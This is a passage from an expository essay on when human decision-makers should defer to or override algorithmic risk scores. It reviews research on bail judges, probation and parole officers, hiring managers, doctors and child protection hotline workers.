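An accuracy of 80% is an average over many kinds of case. The algorithm might have been trained mainly on adults and be right about only 60% of children's wrists, while the doctor, a children's specialist, is right about 90% of them. With those figures, the formula puts the algorithm's chance of being right in a dispute at 14%, down from 63%. A hospital that told her to defer because the algorithm was better on average would be advising her badly about most of her patients.

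Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that anyone dividing work between people and algorithms needs case-by-case estimates of both sides' errors. These estimates are hard to get because few organisations record what the person thought before seeing the score, and dividing cases into finer categories leaves fewer past cases in each.

Following whichever side is more confident can produce worse decisions than always following the less accurate side, even when both sides are calibrated. Such a rule would favour a judge who is 90% sure over a tool whose prediction is close to 50%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no can do worse than the less accurate side, unless the rule in effect always follows the same side.

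Following the more confident side can fail even when both sides are calibrated. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 defendants a 90% chance of missing court and 90 of them miss it, so she is perfectly calibrated. The tool agrees with her about those 90 but gives the other ten, who all appear, only a 40% chance of missing court. It can be calibrated too, if enough of the other people it scores at 40% miss court. A rule that followed the more confident side would side with the judge in all ten disputes and be wrong every time, because her 90% was accurate for the whole group but not for those ten.

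Peng and colleagues allow one exception, when one side is completely certain and, because it is calibrated, never wrong in those cases. One side could then make all the decisions while the other stepped in only to correct obvious mistakes. A judge who can see that the file belongs to a different man is close to that certainty, but a strong feeling about the defendant is not enough. Without such certainty, the theorem implies that an organisation needs either independent errors or a record of how the two sides' past predictions related to each other and to the outcomes. Zöller and colleagues had such a record. They used one part of their cases to set the weights for doctors and models, and tested those weights on the rest. A court usually has less to go on because of selective labels.

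### A reviewer who copies one side

The 84.5% also assumed that the reviewer judged each case independently. If the reviewer always copies the algorithm, accuracy is 80%, the same as if the hospital had deferred to the algorithm without paying for 38 reviews. If the reviewer always copies the doctor, accuracy falls to 70%.

A reviewer is more likely to copy one side only some of the time, and this is harder to spot. Suppose the 75% reviewer is junior to the doctor, sides with her automatically in half of the disputes and judges the rest independently. Overall accuracy falls to about 77%, below what the hospital would get by deferring. Copying her in about three disputes out of ten is enough to eliminate the benefit of review. If the reviewer instead copies the algorithm in half of the disputes, half of the benefit remains. Hiding which answer came from whom prevents copying out of loyalty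 or because of rank, and having the reviewer read the X-ray before seeing either answer prevents copying altogether. Breast screening programmes have measured how well such reviews work in practice.

### Choosing what to review

Few organisations can review every dispute, so they need a way to choose which ones to review. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) showed that a model could predict from patients' data which cases doctors would disagree on, and proposed sending those for a second opinion. This is sensible if second opinions tend to help in cases where doctors are likely to disagree.

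Human review isn't always worthwhile. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and the task was to predict the average score that human reviewers gave the paper. Human judgements could be added on only a few of the ten aspects, and the researchers compared several rules for choosing which ones.

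Their preferred rule scores each aspect by multiplying two quantities: how much the human judgement varies in ways the model's assessment does not predict, and how strongly that variation bears on the paper's final score. Another rule chose the aspects with the largest expected gap between the model's and the humans' judgements. With two aspects per paper, choosing by expected disagreement made the average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger on a ten-point scale, about as bad as choosing at random. That is substantial, since for one of the models all ten human judgements together reduced the error only from about 0.70 to 0.48. The preferred rule reached the same 0.48 with three judgements.

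A large gap between two judgements is not always worth investigating. If a model rates every paper's clarity two points too high, anyone who knows this can subtract two points without asking a reviewer. A human judgement that is impossible to predict is also not worth asking for if it makes no difference to the final score. But a rule that considered only how much a judgement mattered to the score, and ignored how well the model could already predict it, did significantly worse than random choice in 11 of 18 comparisons.

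The evidence is indirect because the rules selected aspects within a paper, not whole cases, and a language model had extracted the "human judgements" from existing reviews. On these papers, the preferred rule also selected the same three aspects every time (the evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done as well. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues recommend that people always check such rare but serious matters, whatever the rule selects. They also recommend full reviews of a random sample. In a hospital or a court, this would be one of the few ways to find cases where the person and the algorithm agree and are both wrong.

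Their reasoning applies to whole cases better than their numbers do. Suppose a pretrial officer has time to call one defendant's employer, and defendants are released if their risk of missing court is below 30%. For the first defendant, the judge's estimate is 5% and the tool's is 29%. For the second, the judge's is 27% and the tool's is 33%. The first gap is four times as wide, but both estimates support release, so a call that confirmed either one would not change the decision. The second defendant's estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the officer should call that employer, provided the employer is likely to know something that bears on whether the defendant will come to court.

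## When judges and managers overrule an algorithm, are they usually right?

When nobody reviews a disputed case, the decision-maker must either defer to the algorithm or overrule it. Psychologists argued about how well experts make that choice long before courts had risk scores. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would get good grades. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts.

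Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you hear that he has just broken his leg. He will almost certainly stay at home, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in data on cinema-going. Psychologists still call a fact like this a "broken leg".

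In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in the journal *Science* that experts who are free to depart from a formula make more bad corrections than good ones, because most of the facts that strike them as exceptional are less certain or less telling than a broken leg. They accepted that real exceptions exist. But if a judge spots five of them and imagines fifteen more, she corrects five recommendations and spoils fifteen, so she would have done better to follow the formula every time.

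### The outcomes nobody sees

Only bail judges' lenient overrides have visible outcomes, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court. Counting the overrides that turned out well or badly therefore can't show whether judges are usually right to overrule. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the much more numerous recommendations to release, so the two kinds of override were about equally common. This problem, known as selective labels, thus hid the results of roughly half the overrides.

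Researchers can't simply assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because that presumes the judge learned nothing useful about him, which is the point in dispute. If she jailed him because he had threatened a witness, he was probably more dangerous than the released people who shared his score. But without any assumption, the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues considered the two extremes, in which every jailed defendant would have behaved well or every one would have offended or missed court, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

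They got round the problem by using the court's rota. The court sat day and night with about 60 judges taking turns, so which of the judges working a given kind of shift a defendant got was largely luck. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but the strictest released just over 70% of them and the most lenient more than 95%. Because a lenient judge jails few people, most of the outcomes in her cases are known, and they show roughly what would have happened if the people a strict judge jailed had been released.

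The calculation starts with all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cutoff. For each judge, it uses the share of these defendants the judge released and the share of those released who then missed court dates or were arrested again (together, "misconduct"). Plotting each judge as a point and extending a line through the points to a release rate of 100% gives the misconduct rate to expect if everyone at or below the cutoff had been released. That rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. Repeating the calculation at other cutoffs shows how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

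Each judge can then be compared with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm's choice is the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Either way 20 people are jailed, so any difference in misconduct comes from which 20 are jailed. Disagreement about the release threshold therefore doesn't affect the result. A judge who was more lenient than the court's policy but ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

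### What overriding did to misconduct

The study covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues, while the 90% and 10% figures appear in both that paper and the version published in 2025.

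They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way, but another result points in the same direction. The 83% of defendants who were free before trial had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the court had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only around 9% if released. The uncertainty in the 14.7% alone means that this rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 20%, so the figures don't establish that the court jailed the lower-risk defendants. They do suggest that the judges were not good at identifying the higher-risk ones.

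The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge in that group could have spotted many genuine exceptions and still done worse than the algorithm because she wrongly saw even more, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl feared. The study cannot show which of her overrides were right.

Some of the errors may also come from what defendants could afford rather than how judges assessed their risk. The study counts defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail a judge set. If a judge set the same bail for two men with the same risk and only the richer one could pay, the study would treat her as having chosen to release him and detain the other.

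These judges also had little chance to learn things that a tool could not take into account. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked the defendant anything. The report did contain facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. But the results provide little evidence about judges who have listened to a defendant at length or had someone phone his employer.

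Within those limits, the finding is robust. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In every group of defendants they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. That algorithm was a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95% against a more sophisticated one built from the same facts.

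### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to grade each one reliably, so the researchers separated the judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm from the rest. On average, judges in the first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the rest lowered it by 1.5 points. Judges' results in the first half of the period were a good guide to their results in the second half, which would not have been the case if the good results were luck.

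Experience did not explain which judges were in the stronger group, and neither did sex, race, party, a law degree, time as a prosecutor or how often a judge overrode the tool. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group, but with so many characteristics tested, one link of that strength could easily arise by chance.

The stronger and weaker judges also used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. The two models performed about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference in performance therefore came from what the judges added to the recorded facts, which was mostly knowledge for the stronger group and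 mostly noise for the weaker one.

Some of the noise is visible in the reports. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct. An out-of-state address must have looked like a good reason to overrule the algorithm, since someone who lives far away seems likely to miss court.

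The weaker judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for those unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Across all judges, the extra detentions were concentrated among defendants the tool had rated low-risk, and the misconduct rate barely changed.

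In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and less to race. Their decisions were consistent with this: they were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to order conditions concerning drugs or alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Their better results may therefore not come only from better forecasting. If treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, a judge who ordered it would have less misconduct on her record even if her predictions were no better than a colleague's. She would still have been right to depart from the algorithm, but because she had a better remedy rather than better knowledge of the risk.

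### Judges who had not seen the score

Other research compares judges' predictions with those of algorithms the judges never consulted. It doesn't measure how well judges override, but a judge who predicts badly on her own has less reason to trust her judgement when an algorithm disagrees with her.

In the best-known example, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) built an algorithm from past bail cases and simulated what would have happened had it made the decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who summarise the version published in 2018, the algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. Strict judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of risk, rather than choosing the most dangerous of the people whom lenient judges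 would have released. A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges did, as Angelova and colleagues found for the weaker judges in the city they studied.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and reached a more cautious result. By Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases in which those errors occurred improved results. Whether letting it decide every case was better or worse depended on how much weight one gives to each kind of mistake. The 20% is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' 90% because Rambachan counts only judges whose errors follow a pattern that can be proved from the data, while Angelova and colleagues count judges whose results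 fall short for any reason, including random inconsistency.

Parole offers another way around selective labels, because most people who are denied parole are eventually released. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested its algorithm on people who had been denied parole and were released when their sentences ended. It estimates that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. These people's outcomes were observed rather than inferred from other people's, although they were older when they got out and might have behaved worse if released sooner.

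Lack of feedback may be part of the explanation, since bail judges seldom learn right after a decision whether it was correct. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated an experiment in which online workers had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. In three other datasets the algorithm did better than people, and its lead was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right.

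### Probation and parole officers

The largest study of overrides comes from the American federal probation service. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) followed 259,571 people whose officers had scored them on a 15-item tool that assigns one of four supervision levels. Officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one. The researchers compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted a new arrest within two years, using the AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

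| Reason for the override | People | AUC of the tool's levels | AUC of the adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy, such as severe mental illness | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| The officer's own discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the policy on sex offences, which put 93% of the people it affected in the top level and so barely distinguished between them. The test is a little unfair to that policy, because officers who follow it are worried about a rare and very serious crime, while the study counted any new arrest. The discretionary overrides are better evidence about judgement. Officers usually used them to move people up one level, most often from the lowest to the second. The people overridden to the second level were no riskier than the lowest group.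 Of these people, 7.6% were arrested again, compared with 20.6% of those the tool itself had put at the second level.

One cause of the lost accuracy is probably double counting. Officers most often gave drug or alcohol problems as their reason for a discretionary override, and Cohen and colleagues point out that the tool already covers some of the most common reasons. Officers had to justify each of these overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but these requirements did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

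This argument has a gap, because closer supervision might itself have prevented arrests. An officer could then have been right about the danger and still look wrong in the figures. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but both figures count the same people, so they would match whatever effect supervision had. An earlier federal study, which they cite, compared people whose risk level had been overridden with others at the same original level and found similar arrest rates. Either the officers had detected no extra danger, or supervision had offset the danger they detected.

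Studies of other tools, most of them Canadian, also tend to find that overrides make predictions less accurate. In one of them, Guay and Parent (2018), officers lowered more risk levels than they raised and accuracy still fell, so excessive caution is not the only reason overrides do worse. In Ohio, where staff overrode the tool for 7% of young offenders, the fall in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

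*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels of supervision. Officers chose a stricter level than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and a more lenient one for 941. After statistical adjustments, stricter supervision was associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower over three years, while more lenient supervision was associated with no significant change. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion reduces reoffending and can save staff time without increasing reoffending.

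The same numbers could appear whether the officers chose well or badly. People who were unlikely to reoffend anyway would also have had fewer arrests, and strict supervision would have been wasted on them. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers would have picked the more dangerous people, so the true benefit is probably even larger, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. The people who got stricter supervision were slightly older than those for whom officers followed the algorithm, and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, though more for violence. Taking criminal history into account shrank the estimated benefit from 8 points to 6, which suggests the group was at lower risk of arrest to begin with. If strict supervision prevents crime, it might also have done so for whoever received it. To show that officers have good judgement, a study would have to find that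 the people they selected benefited more than others with the same score would have.

### Hiring managers

Employers also face the selective labels problem, since a firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire someone with a poor result over someone with a better one, and some did so far more often than others. Angelova and colleagues report that the managers who made many exceptions ended up with worse staff. If those managers had been acting on private information, such as an impressive interview, their staff should have been better.

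The study measured a hire's quality mainly by how long the person stayed. That matters to a call centre that has to keep replacing staff, but a manager may also want someone who is fast or kind to customers, even if that person stays only six months. The result is strong evidence that managers cannot tell who will stay, but weaker evidence that they hire the wrong people.

Frequent exceptions can be justified, so how often people override a recommendation is weak evidence of whether they are right to. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Amy Finkelstein and others (2022), which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Another study they cite, of patients with an irregular heartbeat, found no measurable justification for most departures from the guidelines.

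### A trial in which the tool did worse

The main evidence in favour of judges comes from the only randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment scores and a recommendation before the first decision about release, and in the others the judge decided without them. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and a small or large cash bail.

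Randomisation deals with part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 620 of those in the group with scores get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, compared with 600 in the group without. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but the group with scores must contain about 20 fewer people who had to pay cash bail needlessly. We can therefore work out the difference in false positives without knowing the total in either group.

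Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the rates of false positives and false negatives in the real trial did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and decisions matched the recommendation about 70% of the time. They consider the trial reasonably large, but it could have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 points in Angelova and colleagues' city. If the cases were split evenly between the groups, a difference in an outcome that occurs about 30% of the time would have had to be at least about four percentage points to be statistically significant.

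The other finding challenges the case for deferring more strongly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) used the same trial to estimate that the tool deciding alone would have made more errors than the judge, imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but language models have improved so much since then that this result has little bearing on current ones. If the tool alone would have done worse than a judge who departed from it in 30% of cases, those departures probably helped on balance.

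The two findings can be reconciled because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depended on the thresholds chosen for cash bail. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations if its thresholds are too strict. A judge who overrides such a tool is correcting the policy, and can succeed without ranking defendants any better than the tool does. The court could get much of the same benefit by changing the thresholds.

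The places and tools also differed. The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city was developed and updated using data on local defendants, while the Public Safety Assessment is a national tool. It is hard to say how much this matters, because nobody has run a similar trial in a court with a locally built tool. The comparison with the tool alone is also less direct than the rest of the trial, because the tool did not set bail for any group of defendants.

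### Decisions that rest on more than risk

Bail is the most favourable setting for this kind of research because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, a judge may accept a tool's prediction that an embezzler is unlikely to steal again, but still send him to prison because he deserves it. It would be a mistake to count that decision as a prediction error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the term "omitted payoff problem" for studies that score decisions on one goal when the decision-maker properly had several.

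In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and its influence faded over time. Stevenson and Doleac simulated following the tool in every case and found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Whether the judges were wrong to resist depends on how one weighs a year in prison against a small increase in crime, which data on reoffending cannot settle. They also assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which ignores whatever else the judges knew.

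Some reasons for departing from an algorithm's recommendation are better than others, even when they have nothing to do with risk. In Virginia, age, employment and marital status were associated with lenient departures, and some of these factors can reasonably be defended. A young offender may be less to blame for a crime, even though youth usually raises a risk score. But Black defendants also received longer sentences than the recommendations implied, and no legitimate aim of sentencing explains that. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same underlying risk. These judges also tended to be more accurate, so the other judges' larger gaps generally can't be justified by greater accuracy.

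Judges' own interests can also affect whether they follow an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual habits soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. The defendants had not become more dangerous in election season, so at least some of these judges were deciding whether to follow the algorithm based on how a mistake would look.

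Even in bail decisions, where risk is supposed to be the only consideration, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and that decision can matter more than who makes the better predictions. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 instances of misconduct a year and save society about $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, whose extra earnings and benefits would be worth about $58 million. It would also lead to roughly 170 more instances of misconduct, which would cost about $1.6 million at the same cost per instance. These figures use the lowest available cost for each type of offence, and a court that feared a single murder would put the cost much higher. But on these figures, a judge who overrode the tool out of a general preference for release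 could do more good than one who was better than the tool at identifying dangerous defendants.

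## Do child protection workers catch the algorithm's mistakes?

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Human judgement has done better in research on child protection. These cases usually begin when someone such as a teacher, police officer or relative phones a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The agency then has to decide whether to investigate the family. Wrongly closing the report may leave a child in danger, while wrongly investigating puts a family through an intrusive inquiry and uses up a visit that another child needed.

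Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its hotline workers a risk score since August 2016. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), the aim was to make better use of existing data when a report comes in. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool draws on records of earlier reports, criminal cases, welfare benefits and mental health treatment. One model predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report.

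Workers can usually override the score on their own authority. But if any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the report.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For about a year and a half after the launch, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's past, so the tool might have scored a family with three earlier investigations as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. No agency could ethically give workers false scores on purpose, so the fault created a rare natural experiment.

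In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score displayed to the worker and the worker's decision. They excluded reports that the county must investigate by law, such as allegations of sexual abuse, leaving 11,802 reports. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have been equally likely to investigate reports with the same displayed score, whether it was right or wrong.

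| What the screen displayed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all reports | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers and supervisors overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated about twice as large a share of those whose score was too low as of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated those reports about as often as correctly scored ones.

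Workers could notice errors because they also knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still listed the family history that the tool had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. It may have helped that the tool displayed no reasons for its scores. A line on the screen reading "no earlier investigations" might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

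A worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the reports with understated scores, so the table alone can't show that workers were correcting the tool. But the tool's launch did change their decisions. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory flag. Workers may have investigated some of these additional reports to avoid the trouble of getting a supervisor's approval, rather than because they trusted the score.

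The fault also did not affect reports at random, because a zero in place of a count changes the score only if the family had something on record. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the worker. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. Workers who recognised the error and corrected for it would have treated the two groups alike. The higher odds suggest that the affected reports were more alarming in ways that the score did not capture, so the unadjusted percentages probably exaggerate how many errors workers spotted.

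The later paper also found a slight automation bias. A mistaken mandatory flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and these investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, although both estimates are imprecise. Workers evidently overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones, but still investigated some reports they would have closed without a flag.

### What caseworkers say when a score surprises them

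Records of decisions don't show why people depart from a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county has a similar tool, which predicts removal from the home within two years. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) reports that before the county adopted the tool, staff closed the reports on a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and investigated a large proportion of those with the lowest. Either staff were missing dangerous cases or they knew things that the records did not contain.

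The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed each report and reached an initial view before looking at the score, and some made a game of guessing it first. If the score matched their view, teams moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores on the 1-to-20 scale but ignored those in the middle. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score (under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20), but the teams discussed only the score. A middling score can still be informative. If a team is leaning towards an investigation because of a family's long record, a 10 suggests that the record is no worse than usual for families in the system.

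When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for a flaw in the tool. They said it relied too heavily on old history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context, such as who the child was now living with. Some objections were sound. The tool had no information about the current report, so it could not take a fresh injury into account. Others were based on guesses about how the tool worked. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

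The teams applied these objections selectively. A tool that doesn't use the current report can be wrong whether or not its prediction matches the team's judgement.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both scores prompted staff to reconsider a doubt or a gap in their reasoning.

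Across the recorded reports, scores had no detectable relationship with decisions. But the sample was small, and a ten-point higher score could still have raised the odds of investigation by as much as 80%. In the larger trial that supplied the transcripts, teams with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had received three hours of training and some admitted they had not read the materials.

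### A trial that measured harm to children

We can't tell from the transcripts whether children would have been safer if staff had followed the scores. *Better Together?* describes a randomised trial in another Colorado county that gives better evidence on outcomes. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and randomly assigned whether the team deciding about a household could see its score. Teams of about five read out the report, looked up the score if they could, and talked until they agreed. When the score was available, they used it at least 73% of the time.

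The evidence that the tool protected children is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers measured harm with hospital records that were unavailable to both the teams and the tool. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, although chance could fairly easily produce a change that large (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment also fell, but there were too few to draw a conclusion.

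The teams achieved this without following the score closely. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. Instead, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When teams had access to the score, later harm among the children whose reports they closed was 0.06 standard deviations lower, and they found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6%.

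The most relevant result for disputed cases concerns children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed. These children's later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams had no access to the score, but only about 0.1 when they did (*p* = 0.07 for the difference). Closing a high-risk report was apparently safer when the team knew it was overriding a high score.

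Notes from the meetings suggest how the score may have helped. Teams with access to it more often mentioned custody, other children in the home, and whether a concern was new or old. The benefits were mostly in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers think the score summarised a messy history and so let teams focus on what had changed.

The estimated benefit is surprisingly large for such a modest change. Teams closed the reports on about 70% of the children, so reducing potential harm in that group by 0.06 standard deviations moved about 0.04 standard deviations, averaged over all children, into the group they investigated. For total harm to fall by 0.05, the investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm and a little more. Few interventions work that well, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

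The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers simulated one that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They knew a child's outcome only when the simulated decision matched the real one, and otherwise had to assume how much an investigation helps. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that any child it did not select would have been no worse off without the investigation that workers had ordered. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm under realistic assumptions, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for showing workers a score than for letting them override it.

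### Racial gaps with and without the workers

A tool that relies on past contact with public agencies will tend to give higher scores to the groups those agencies have dealt with most. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the tool decide alone and investigated every child in a report scoring 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 in the workers' actual decisions.

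The county then supplied better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, and the main result hardly changed.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
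| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the tool, because the simulated policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while workers investigated 47%. But a much higher threshold would not have removed the difference. If the county had investigated only children with a mandatory flag, about a quarter of the total, the gap would still have been nearly 12 points.

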